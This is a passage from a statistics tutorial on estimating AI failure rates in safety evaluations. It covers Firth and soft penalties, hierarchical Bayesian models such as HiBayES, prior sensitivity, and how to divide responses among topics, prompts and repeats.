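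With a single failure rate and no predictors, Firth's correction amounts to adding half a failure and half a non-failure to the data. Suppose the true rate is 10%, or −2.20 in log-odds, and each study has 20 independent responses. About 12% of studies will have no failures. Maximum likelihood estimates their log-odds as minus infinity, so its estimates have no finite average across studies. Firth's estimates average −2.18.

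In the separated version of the running example, all ten failures are among the 40 responses on medical topics, and the other 60 responses have none. In an ordinary logistic regression, Firth's correction adds half a response to each of the four cells. The odds ratio for "medical" becomes (10.5 × 60.5)/(30.5 × 0.5), or 42, instead of infinity. The usual 95% interval runs from about 2 to 750, so the correction shows that medical topics are worse but gives little idea of how much worse. Even this wide interval treats responses on the same topic as independent.

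The correction improves the estimated log-odds but makes the estimated failure rates somewhat worse, because the added responses pull every rate towards 50%. One failure in 400 responses gives an estimate of 0.37% instead of 0.25%. The bias is much larger if the analyst gives each of the 20 topics its own fixed effect, because the correction then adds ten imaginary failures to the ten real ones and raises the average rate from 10% to 17%. Separate uniform priors bias small clusters in the same way, but more severely.

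### Keeping σ above zero

Firth's method covers only fixed effects. For σ, Yeojin Chung and colleagues suggested in 2013 adding log σ to the log-likelihood, which is equivalent to using a prior density proportional to σ. Because log σ falls to minus infinity as σ approaches zero, the estimate can't be zero. They worked mainly with linear multilevel models and showed that when the maximum likelihood estimate is zero, the penalized estimate is about one standard error above zero, so it is still compatible with the data.

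The penalty does not stop σ from growing without limit, because log σ keeps increasing with σ. In the earlier case of two topics that always fail and 18 that never do, both the penalty and the likelihood therefore push σ towards infinity.

Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2022), in *Maximum softly-penalized likelihood for mixed effects logistic regression*, designed a penalty for both problems at once. For a regression with one random intercept per cluster, the software maximizes

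ℓ(β, σ) + c × ½ log det(XᵀWX) + c × D(log σ).

The middle term is Firth's penalty, computed as if there were no random effects. D(x) equals −x²/2 when x is between −1 and 1, and ½ − |x| otherwise, so it is highest at σ = 1 and falls without limit as σ approaches zero or infinity. The multiplier is c = 2√(k/n), where k is the number of fixed coefficients and n is the number of responses. It shrinks as n grows, which is why the penalty is called "soft".

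Sterzinger and Kosmidis prove that the estimates are always finite, with σ never zero and correlations between random effects never plus or minus one. Their proof covers the exact likelihood. For the approximations in lme4, they rely on numerical experiments, in which they found no exceptions. Under standard conditions, the estimates are also as accurate as maximum likelihood estimates in large samples.

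The table shows these penalties applied to the running example and to the version in which the ten failures fall in ten different topics. The last row is the default in the R package blme, as Sterzinger and Kosmidis describe it.

| Penalty | σ, running example | σ, ten failures in ten topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0 |
| Soft penalty | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| log σ | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 × log σ | 2.2 | 0.6 |

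With ten failures in ten topics, a σ of 0.5 gives topics without failures a rate of about 9% and the others about 11%, which differs little from 10% for all of them. A σ of 0.2 changes almost nothing. The soft penalty solves the numerical problem of the singular fit, but an evaluator who reported only its estimate would still make the topics look nearly identical. The interval for σ, which ran from 0 to just over 1, is still more informative than any of these estimates.

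### How well the soft penalty works

Sterzinger and Kosmidis tried the methods on data from an experiment on coral-eating sea stars. Corals housed crabs, shrimp, both or neither, and the researchers recorded 80 outcomes in ten blocks. When one unusual observation is removed, the data are separated. Two optimizers returned intercepts of 15.88 and 15.37 for the unpenalized regression, although the true maximum is at infinity.

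The blme package gave finite estimates, but they depended on how the analyst coded the treatments. With normal priors, the odds ratio between "neither" and "both" was 113 if "neither" was the reference category and 314 if "both" was. For the same outcomes, the soft penalty gave an odds ratio of about 15,000 under either coding. When the data are separated, the likelihood sets no upper limit on the effect, so the size of the penalty largely determines the estimate.

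A simulation compared the methods' accuracy on 10,000 data sets generated from a regression fitted to all 80 observations. Maximum likelihood had estimation problems in 9.25% of them. The blme estimates varied little, but their bias was often as large as their standard deviation, and their nominal 95% intervals missed the true coefficients too often. The soft penalty largely avoided both faults. In a second example, with 464 responses from 29 people and two random effects per person, blme's penalty prevented zero variances but allowed estimates of around 800.

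These simulations favour the soft penalty to some extent. In the first, the true effects came from an experiment with strong treatments, and priors centred on zero do worst when effects are large. In the second, the true values were the soft penalty's own estimates. An evaluator who expects an update to change the odds of failure by a factor of two or three would probably lose less from blme's stronger priors. Recoding the predictors leaves the soft-penalty results unchanged, and that advantage doesn't depend on the simulation.

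### Averaging over σ

A penalized fit still treats its single value of σ as known when it calculates the topics' rates. A full Bayesian analysis puts a prior on σ, as well as on the intercept and coefficients, and averages over all plausible values. The variance of a topic's failure rate then has two parts:

average over σ of (variance for a given σ) + variance over σ of (mean for a given σ).

A fit with a single σ leaves out the second part. In the running example, the worst topic's mean failure rate is 16% if σ is 0.5, 29% if σ is 1 and 51% if σ is 3. With σ fixed at its best-fitting value, the rate has a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Averaging over σ with a fairly wide prior raises the standard deviation to about 20 points.

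The difference is much larger when the single estimate of σ is zero, as it is with ten failures in ten topics. A Bayesian analysis with a moderate prior would still give a more than 25% probability that σ exceeds 0.5, and would widen the topics' intervals to account for that.

Andrew Gelman's 2006 paper on priors for variance parameters is the usual starting point for choosing the prior on σ. Software manuals of the time often recommended an inverse-gamma prior with tiny parameters for the variance σ², because it looked uninformative. Gelman showed that when σ might be close to zero, the results depend heavily on the exact values of those parameters. He suggested a uniform prior on σ itself as a default. When there are only a few groups, he suggested a half-Cauchy or similar prior, which makes very large values less probable. Many analysts now use a half-normal prior, the positive half of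 a bell curve centred on zero, which makes large values even less probable.

### What a prior means in failure rates

Priors on the log-odds scale are hard to judge by eye, so an analyst should convert them to failure rates before using them. The most common mistake is to give the intercept a normal prior with a huge variance in the belief that this is neutral. For normal priors centred on zero, the conversion gives:

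| Standard deviation in log-odds | Chance of a rate from 10% to 90% | Chance of a rate below 1% or above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | under 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 86% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 34% | 36% |
| 10 | 17% | 65% |
| 100 | 2% | 96% |

The prior in the last row puts nearly all its probability on the model almost never failing or almost always failing. With plenty of failures, the data would outweigh the prior. But if an evaluator saw no failures in 15 independent responses, this prior would lead to a 97% probability that the true rate is below 0.1%, which 15 responses alone can't support.

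A standard deviation of 1 causes the opposite problem for safety tests. It gives a failure rate below 10% a prior probability of 1.4%. After 15 responses without a failure, the most probable log-odds correspond to a failure rate of 13%. After 100 such responses, they correspond to 3.4%, which is above the one-sided upper bound of 3.0% calculated from the counts alone.

A better prior for rare failures would be centred on a low rate. A normal prior on the log-odds with mean −3 and standard deviation 1.5 has a median failure rate of 4.7%, and its middle 95% runs from 0.3% to 48%. After no failures in 15 responses, the most probable log-odds under this prior correspond to a rate of 2.3%.

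Priors on predictors' coefficients need the same translation. A standard normal prior on a coefficient puts 95% of its weight on odds ratios between 1/7 and 7. That may be reasonable for a small update, but RefusalBench's odds ratio of 21 between companies corresponds to a coefficient three standard deviations from zero. For σ, the analyst should calculate how much the prior allows topics to differ, as in the sensitivity analysis below.

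### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework and software package for this kind of analysis. The paper recommends hierarchical Bayesian regressions for AI evaluations, with responses grouped by task, domain and AI model. It models correct answers, but the mathematics is the same for failures.

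In the simplest example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers coding and reasoning questions. The regression is

- correct answers in domain j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j);
- log-odds of p_j ~ Normal(μ, σ);
- σ ~ half-normal with a standard deviation of 0.1.

The prior for the overall mean μ is centred on 50% and combines a standard normal with a smaller adjustment. The estimates were 47% (95% interval 44% to 49%) from 1,257 coding responses and 84% (83% to 85%) from 6,768 reasoning responses.

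The conventional 95% interval for coding is 47% plus or minus 2.8 points, almost exactly the same as the Bayesian one. Luettgau and colleagues warn that conventional standard errors are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals and so invite overconfidence, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on each side. They also say that the pooled average overestimates overall performance because reasoning questions dominate it. The pooled average would be about 78%, and an average that counts the two domains equally would be roughly 66%. As with clusters A and B earlier, both figures are valid, and an analyst could calculate either without a Bayesian model.

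The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on the two domains, each divided into two benchmarks. The regression and ordinary t-tests found the same two differences. The third example covers four AI models on GAIA, the set of tests for AI assistants, at different levels of reasoning effort. Most tasks were always or never solved, and a hierarchical beta-binomial model predicted the results better than a binomial one. More reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, and o1 on all but the hardest tasks.

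The workflow includes sensible checks on the computation. Luettgau and colleagues run four chains with 2,000 warm-up steps each and keep 2,000 to 4,000 draws. They then look for:

- no, or very few, divergences, which are warnings that the sampler couldn't follow the shape of the distribution;
- R̂ close to 1;
- a large effective number of draws after allowing for the resemblance between successive ones;
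- plots in which the chains mix thoroughly.

They also recommend a prior predictive check, in which the analyst simulates results from the priors alone and judges whether they look plausible. This check would catch the two unsuitable intercept priors described above.

With sparse data, it is unsafe to treat two AI models as equivalent because one model's uncertainty interval lies entirely within the other's. An interval based on five responses is so wide that it will often contain the whole interval based on a hundred, so a lack of data would count as evidence that the models perform equally. It is better to choose a difference small enough to ignore and calculate the probability that the true difference is smaller.

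### Does it work with fewer than 20 data points?

Luettgau and colleagues claim that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's web summary of the paper, *HiBayES*, adds that this can reduce the data required and the cost of testing. Partial pooling makes robust estimates from so little data possible if a small cluster belongs to a large set of similar ones. But the paper reports no simulations of coverage at that size, and its "low data" example has ten attempts per task and 11,650 observations in total.

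The half-normal prior with standard deviation 0.1 shows why results from large data sets don't carry over to small ones. In the first example, thousands of responses outweighed the prior, and the two domains were 37 points apart. With five responses per topic, the same prior would make nearly all topics look alike. In the running example, it would give the topic with three failures in five responses an estimated failure rate of 10.2%. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors "mildly informative", but this one is very informative when clusters are small.

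*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper, has since tested *HiBayES* with different amounts of data. It compared naive confidence intervals, a bootstrap that resamples items, a cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian regressions. On question-and-answer benchmarks, it found that methods that ignore the grouping gave biased estimates and could suggest differences between AI models that weren't real. On a test of AI agents, the cluster bootstrap's estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data, while the regression's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to it.

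Stability is useful, but a stable estimate can still be inaccurate. An estimate that gave three-quarters of the weight to a fixed prior and a quarter to the data would be a quarter as sensitive as one based on the data alone, whether or not the prior was right. A convincing test would start from known true effects and count how often each method's intervals contain them. The paper also implements its models in the HiBayES package and is meant to encourage their use, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

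### An automatic repair in the novice-uplift study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* uses these repairs in a large applied analysis. The study had 57 participants and compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Language models and text searches coded the participants' written answers for features such as correcting a major error or meeting a refusal. For yes-or-no features, the study used the variational Bayes regressions and fallbacks described earlier, and the last fallback had a ridge penalty.

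A ridge penalty subtracts a multiple of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood, which is the same as giving each coefficient a normal prior centred on zero. The procedure also had a "separation guard", presumably a check that keeps the software from reporting coefficients that are diverging to infinity. Anyone who fits dozens of regressions automatically needs such a check, because nobody will inspect every table of counts.

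To obtain intervals, the study drew 2,000 sets of coefficients from a normal approximation to their uncertainty. It also adjusted for the number of benchmarks tested on each feature. The normal approximation is reasonable when both outcomes are common. Close to separation, a coefficient's plausible values extend much further in one direction than the other, which a symmetric approximation misses. Some intervals were already wide. For example, access to language models raised the frequency of major error correction by an estimated 37 points, with an interval from 6 to 67. For features near separation, intervals that follow the shape of the likelihood or the full posterior would be safer.

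### When the prior supplies the answer

With very few failures, the prior or penalty determines much of the result, which is the most serious objection to all of these methods. For fifteen responses without a failure, the most probable failure rate was 13% under one prior and 2.3% under another. A developer who wanted to report a low rate could choose the second prior and describe it as standard practice.

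Defenders reply that every method makes assumptions of this kind. Firth's correction adds half a failure, and a fit with σ = 0 assumes all topics are the same. Luettgau and colleagues point out that Bayesian analysts at least state their assumptions openly, so others can criticize those assumptions and try alternatives.

This is a good defence of Bayesian analysis against methods that hide their assumptions, but not all methods do. The exact interval uses no prior, and for 15 independent responses without a failure it runs from 0% to 22%, which accurately reflects how little the evaluator knows. A prior is worth using only if it adds real information, for example from earlier tests of similar AI models.

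Priors based on real data can still mislead. Luettgau and colleagues suggest storing the results of past evaluations as priors for new ones. Suppose an older version failed on 2 of 200 responses and the new version fails on 5 of 20. Giving old and new responses equal weight produces an estimate of 7/220, or about 3%, which hides what is probably a serious regression. Results from an earlier version are more reliable for estimating how much topics differ than for judging whether the new version is safe.

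### A sensitivity analysis

The practical answer to the objection is to vary the prior and report what changes. For σ, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Before seeing the results, choose a main prior and several alternatives, from one that makes topics nearly identical to one that allows enormous differences.
2. Translate each into failure rates.
3. Refit the regression under each prior and leave everything else unchanged.
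4. Report the overall rate, the estimates for important topics and any decision that depends on them.

The table does this for the running example, using a simplified calculation that sets the intercept to its best-fitting value for each σ. The second column shows the range of failure rates across the middle 95% of topics if σ is at the prior's 95th percentile and a typical topic has a 10% failure rate.

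| Prior for σ | Widest plausible range of topics | Median σ after the data | Topic with no failures | Topic with three failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, 0.1 | 7% to 14% | 0.07 | 10% | 10% |
| Half-normal, 0.5 | 2% to 43% | 0.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Half-normal, 1 | 0.2% to 84% | 1.1 | 7% | 29% |
| Half-normal, 2.5 | under 0.01% to over 99.9% | 1.6 | 5% | 38% |
| Uniform, 0 to 10 | under 0.01% to over 99.9% | 1.9 | 5% | 41% |

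The overall rate is between 10% and 11% in every row, so the evaluator can report it without worrying about the prior for σ. The estimate for the worst topic depends more on the prior. If the rule is to investigate any topic with an estimate above 20%, only the last three priors would trigger an investigation.

The priors aren't equally credible. The first assumes that no topic is much worse than any other, which is what the evaluation was meant to test. The last two include values of σ at which almost every topic fails nearly always or nearly never. A half-normal prior with standard deviation 1 or 2.5 seems a reasonable main choice. The topic deserves further testing under either one, but the evaluator should report the estimate as "roughly 30% to 40%, depending on the prior."

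When there are fewer failures than this, the prior for the intercept needs the same treatment, because it then also affects the overall rate. If two defensible priors lead to different safety conclusions, neither the data nor a comparison of the priors' convergence diagnostics can settle which conclusion is right.

### Merging clusters or dropping a level

An evaluator can also avoid some of these problems by simplifying the regression. Merging the 20 topics into four groups of five would give each group 25 responses and an average of 2.5 failures. Groups without failures would be less common, and the estimated group rates would be steadier.

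Merging topics hides their individual failure rates. If the worst topic, with a 60% failure rate, is merged with four topics without failures, the group's rate is 12%, close to the overall average. The regression also has only four clusters left from which to estimate σ, and the t-distribution multiplier for cluster-robust intervals rises from 2.09 with 20 clusters to 3.18 with four. Merging works best when the original topics were divided too finely, such as two lists of questions about the same drug. As with shrinkage targets, the evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the failures, because choosing them afterward could hide a bad topic in a large group.

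Merging categories can also remove separation, if the predictor's failure-free category is similar to another one. Combining "children's medicines" with "adult medicines" might leave a useful comparison with other topics. But the coefficient would then describe medicines as a whole, and merging the medical topics with the non-medical ones would remove the comparison.

Dropping a level means deleting its random intercept. An analyst with one response per prompt should leave out the prompt's intercept anyway. With five attempts per prompt, leaving it out treats the attempts as independent once the topic is known. In Kanke's tests of GPT-5.5, two attempts at the same prompt had a correlation of 0.93. For a model that consistent, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.93, or 4.7, and the standard error would be less than half the correct size. Averaging the attempts first, or using cluster-robust standard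 errors, avoids this underestimate.

Some analysts drop the topics' random intercepts after a fit returns σ = 0. This leaves the estimates unchanged but removes the warning and any sign that the responses were grouped. If only the overall rate matters, the analyst can drop them and keep standard errors clustered by topic. Anyone who needs rates for individual topics should keep the intercepts and put a prior on σ.

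## How should a fixed number of responses be divided among clusters and prompts?

To estimate an overall failure rate, an evaluator should spread the responses over as many clusters as possible, with one prompt per cluster and one response per prompt. But estimating the failure rates of individual clusters, or how much they differ, requires several prompts per cluster. Repeating a prompt is worthwhile mainly when new prompts are expensive, or when the evaluator wants to know how consistently that prompt fails.

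### Three sources of variance

Suppose an evaluation has G clusters, m prompts per cluster and K responses per prompt. Each outcome differs from the overall rate p for three reasons: its cluster's rate differs from p, its prompt's rate differs from the cluster's, and the response itself is partly random. If the clusters and prompts are random samples, these deviations are uncorrelated and their variances add up:

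p(1 − p) = V_cluster + V_prompt + V_response.

The study averages over G clusters, Gm prompts and GmK responses, so

variance of the overall rate = V_cluster/G + V_prompt/(Gm) + V_response/(GmK).

*Brittlebench* (2026) derives the same split for benchmark items, altered versions of each item and repeated runs. Adding clusters reduces all three terms, adding prompts to the same clusters reduces only the prompt and response terms, and repeating responses to the same prompts reduces only the response term.

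In the running example, p(1 − p) is 0.09 and V_cluster is a sixth of that, or 0.015. The data can't divide the remaining 0.075 between prompts and responses. If a prompt that failed once would fail again half the time, V_prompt is 0.025 and V_response is 0.05. The evaluator could then spend another 100 responses in three ways:

| Design | Responses | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
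| 20 topics, 5 prompts each, 1 response | 100 | 3.9 points |
| Twice as many responses per prompt | 200 | 3.5 points |
| Twice as many prompts per topic | 200 | 3.4 points |
| Twice as many topics | 200 | 2.7 points |

Even unlimited prompts on the original 20 topics would only reduce the standard error to 2.7 points.

### The best design depends on the estimand

With 100 responses and one response per prompt, the evaluator has to choose between covering more topics and using more prompts per topic. The table assumes a failure rate of 10% and an intraclass correlation of 1/6. The third column gives the typical error of a topic's partially pooled estimate when both values are known. The last column gives the standard error, under the beta-binomial model, of the correlation estimated from pairs of responses when the overall rate is known.

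| Design | Standard error of the overall rate | Typical error for one topic | Standard error of the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 topics of 1 | 3.0 points | 11.2 points | cannot be estimated |
| 50 topics of 2 | 3.2 points | 10.4 points | 0.21 |
| 20 topics of 5 | 3.9 points | 8.7 points | 0.17 |
| 10 topics of 10 | 4.7 points | 7.1 points | 0.18 |

The first design, with one response for each of 100 topics, is best for estimating the overall rate but of little use for anything else. Estimating 10% for every topic would give a typical error of 12.2 percentage points, and using each topic's single response reduces that error by only one point. Even that reduction requires taking the correlation between responses on the same topic from another study, because no topic here has two responses to compare. For example, ten failures among the 100 responses fit a model with a σ of 0 exactly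 as well as one with a σ of 3 and a lower intercept.

Using 20 topics of five is a reasonable compromise, but the standard error of the estimated correlation is still as large as the correlation itself. Using ten topics of ten is no better, because a few unusual topics can dominate the estimate.

Costs matter too. For the overall rate, the best number of prompts per topic is

√((cost of a new topic / cost of a new prompt) × (V_prompt + V_response)/V_cluster),

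where the cost of a prompt includes its one response. The second ratio is 5 in the running example, so five prompts per topic would be right if devising a topic cost as much as five prompts.

### What repeated responses add

If new prompts take no extra effort to obtain, a fixed number of responses gives the most precise estimate when each response comes from a different prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows this for an average with the same structure. With T responses in total and M per prompt, the variance of that average is (M × V_between + V_within)/T, which is smallest when M is 1.

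*How Low Can You Go* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, found that four completions of one prompt carried as much information as 3.2 independent completions for Llama 3.1 8B, but only about 1.3 for the most consistent instruction-tuned model.

If prompts are costly to write, the best number of responses per prompt is √((cost of a prompt / cost of a response) × V_response/V_prompt). With the variances assumed above and a prompt that costs eight times as much as a response, the best number is four. For a model as consistent as GPT-5.5 was in Kanke's tests, the formula gives less than one, so one response per prompt is enough.

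Repeats are much more useful if the estimand is the failure rate on the listed prompts. The choice of prompts then causes no error, and only V_response remains. Five responses to each of the 100 prompts would reduce the standard error of that rate from 2.2 to 1.0 points, but the standard error of the failure rate across similar topics and prompts would only fall from 3.9 to 3.3. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the error from sampling responses prediction noise and the error from sampling prompts data noise.

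Repeats can also show whether a prompt fails consistently. In the running example, the check that needs the fewest extra responses is to send the ten failed prompts again. About 2.6 of them should fail again if all prompts on a topic are alike, and about five if prompts differ as much as assumed above. Ten prompts are too few to be conclusive, and these extra responses shouldn't be counted in the overall rate.

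A pilot can show whether more prompts or more responses per prompt would reduce error more. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance of the average score, so asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of an allocation based on a pilot of 30 questions.

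On AILuminate, a safety benchmark graded by language models, adding graders by contrast helped more than adding wordings or items, because differences between the graders caused 43.8% of the variance. Using three wordings and three graders cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, while using five wordings and eight repetitions cut it by only a further 5% at 120 times the cost.

### How many responses does one cluster need?

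Suppose an evaluator wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a topic's failure rate is below a limit θ. If none of n independent responses fail, the exact upper bound falls below θ once (1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. If one fails, the condition is (1 − θ)ⁿ + nθ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

| Limit | Responses needed with no failures | With one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
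| 1% | 299 | 473 |

These numbers are minimums, and a topic with an acceptably low failure rate can easily fail the test by chance. If a topic's true rate is 2%, 59 responses contain no failures only 30% of the time. To have an 81% chance of showing that this topic is below 5%, the evaluator must plan for 234 responses and allow up to six failures. Twenty such topics require 4,680 responses. The evaluator must also fix the number of responses in advance, because adding responses until the bound falls below the limit makes false claims more common.

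Each response should come from a new prompt. Twelve prompts with five attempts each would give 60 responses, but if the model nearly always repeats its answer to a prompt, they would provide only about as much information as 13 responses to different prompts.

Partial pooling can reduce the number of responses needed. With the beta distribution fitted to the running example, 34 responses without a failure would be enough for a 95% probability that a topic's failure rate is below 5%. This assumes that the topic is exchangeable with the others.

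### Putting responses where they matter most

A study can also decide where to sample as results arrive. For the average rate on a fixed list of N prompts, where prompt i has failure rate pᵢ and gets nᵢ responses, the variance is

(1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ.

For a fixed total number of responses, the variance of the estimated average failure rate across equally weighted prompts is smallest when nᵢ, the number of responses to prompt i, is proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the failure rate on that prompt. Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934. Under it, a prompt on which the model fails half the time should get 3.6 times as many responses as one on which it fails 2% of the time.

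The evaluator doesn't know these rates and has to estimate them from a pilot, which is unreliable when failures are rare. A prompt with a 5% failure rate passes five attempts in a row 77% of the time. Its estimated variance is then zero, and a naive version of the rule would never test it again. In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) found that such rules could do more than ten times worse after sparse pilots. Their method instead draws each variance at random from its plausible values, so groups with little data still get some responses.

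Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, solved the same problem by partial pooling, which gives even a prompt without failures a positive expected variance. Across 107 combinations of model and benchmark, their method reduced the variance by an average of 12.8% with eight responses per task and 33.6% with 64, compared with equal allocation. Allocating responses using the true rates would have reduced it by about 60%. These gains apply only to the listed tasks, since no allocation of repeats can reduce the variance between prompts.

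### Sequential Bayesian evaluation

*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* applies adaptive sampling to the count of prompts above a limit described earlier. The limit here is a threshold for each prompt's pass rate, where a pass is whatever outcome the evaluator is counting, such as refusing a harmful request. In the sequential tests, each prompt starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which becomes Beta(0.5 + r, 0.5 + n − r) after r passes in n responses. If q is the resulting probability that a prompt exceeds the threshold, the variance of the count is the sum of q(1 − q) over all prompts. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

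1. For each prompt, calculate how much this variance would change after one more pass and after one more non-pass.
2. Average the two changes, using a guess at the prompt's pass rate.
3. Send the prompt with the largest expected reduction.
4. Update that prompt's distribution.

The greedy rule uses the average of the prompt's current distribution as the guess in step 2. Thompson sampling draws the guess at random from that distribution, so it explores more.

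With a threshold of 90% and, for simplicity, a uniform prior, a prompt that passes five of five attempts has a 47% probability of having a pass rate above the threshold, so another response is informative. If the prompt passes only one of five, that probability is below 0.01%, and the algorithm does not sample it again.

The paper compared both rules with testing every prompt in rotation. On two agentic benchmarks, ALFWorld (15 simulated household tasks) and GAIA (27 questions), the greedy rule needed 43–44% fewer responses than rotation on average. It needed less than half as many on MT-Bench, where the outcome for each of 80 prompts was which of two models answered better.

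On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, neither rule had a real advantage at a threshold of 95%. GPT-4o mini refused nearly all the requests almost every time, so nearly all needed the same long series of tests. With a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a refusal rate exceeds 95%, but only 13 to be equally sure that it exceeds 80%. At thresholds of 80% or less, the greedy rule could settle most prompts quickly and concentrate on the rest, which saved 54% to 84%.

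The savings on the agentic benchmarks mostly show that the greedy rule reaches the Bayesian model's final estimate sooner. The paper measured error against the estimate that this model gives after seeing every stored response. By that standard, after an average of ten responses per prompt, rotation had 3.0 times the greedy rule's error on ALFWorld and 3.4 times on GAIA. When error was measured against a simple count of prompts whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, the ratios were only 1.02 and 1.11, though that count is also noisy because it uses 20 responses per prompt.

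The greedy rule also works poorly when the total number of responses is very small. On JailbreakBench, it had covered only 26% of the prompts after 100 responses, and it needed 400 responses to cover them all. An evaluator who can collect only enough responses for one per prompt should test every prompt once.

### Why a raw average of adaptive data is biased

Suppose the evaluator in the running example writes 50 new prompts for each of the six topics with failures. If the fitted beta-binomial model is right, about 65 of the 300 new responses will fail. Pooling all 400 responses, old and new, would then give about 75 failures, or 19%, which overstates the rate, as noted earlier.

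Averaging the 20 observed topic rates equally gives 6.8%, which is too low. The topics with failures had high rates partly by chance, and the new responses bring those rates down. Chance also helped keep the other 14 topics free of failures, but they get no new responses, so their rates stay at zero. Partial pooling corrects this by estimating 5% for each of those 14 topics, and its estimates for all 20 topics still average 10%.

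Nie, Tian and colleagues proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) that this downward bias arises when a higher observed average makes a group more likely to be sampled again. In their smallest example, an evaluator would test two topics once each, then give a third response to the topic with more failures, or to the first topic if they tie. If both topics fail 10% of the time, the second topic's observed rate averages 6%.

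The stopping rule can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping once an average crosses an upper boundary biases that average upwards. For instance, suppose an evaluator tests a topic with a 10% failure rate until the first failure, then reports one failure divided by the number of responses. The reported rate averages 26%.

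There are three main remedies:

- **Combine separate averages.** Shen and colleagues calculate one average from the pilot and another from fresh responses, with at least one fresh response to every task, and combine them with weights chosen in advance. The result is unbiased for the listed tasks.
- **Weight by the chance of selection.** *Active Testing* (2021) chooses test items at random with known, unequal probabilities and gives items with a high chance of selection less weight. This doesn't work for the greedy rule, which can give a prompt no chance of selection.
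- **Fit a model to all the data.** As noted earlier, a correctly specified regression that includes the early results can account for the uneven sampling.

### Simulate the study first

No formula covers rare failures, unequal clusters, grading errors and a regression that may not converge. But an evaluator can run the earlier simulation check before collecting any data, using assumed values in place of fitted ones:

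1. Choose several plausible average rates and values of σ, including unfavourable ones. Earlier versions of the model are a good source if they answered each prompt more than once. Miller advises estimating these variances from whole clusters, so that the correlation within them is preserved.
2. For each combination, draw random intercepts for the clusters and prompts, convert them to failure rates and generate the outcomes. Add the grader's errors if they matter.
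3. Run the intended analysis, including any fallback for fits that fail.
4. Count the data sets with no failures, the estimates of σ at zero, the infinite coefficients and the fits that don't converge.
5. Record how often the 95% intervals contain the true value and how wide they are. Data sets with failed fits should stay in this count, because they are often the ones with the fewest failures.
6. Change the numbers of clusters, prompts and responses, and repeat.

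A thousand data sets per combination estimate a coverage of 95% with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

Even rough calculations can rule out a design. With 20 topics of five responses each, an average failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 1/6, 47% of studies would contain no failures, so there would be nothing to fit. With an intercept of −3 and a σ of 1.5, more than a quarter of studies with 50 topics of two responses each would estimate σ as zero, compared with the 15% given earlier for 20 topics of five.

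For a comparison of two models on the same independent prompts, Miller gives a formula that can replace a first round of simulation. To detect a difference of δ with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of prompts should be

7.85 × (ω² + V_A/K_A + V_B/K_B)/δ².

Here ω² is the variance across prompts in the true difference between the models, V_A and V_B are the models' response variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of responses per prompt. In Miller's example with 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The formula relies on a normal approximation, so the evaluator should check its result by simulation when failures are rare.

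If no design with the available number of responses gives reliable intervals for every topic, the evaluator can choose a narrower claim before collecting data, such as an overall rate or an upper bound for two or three critical topics.
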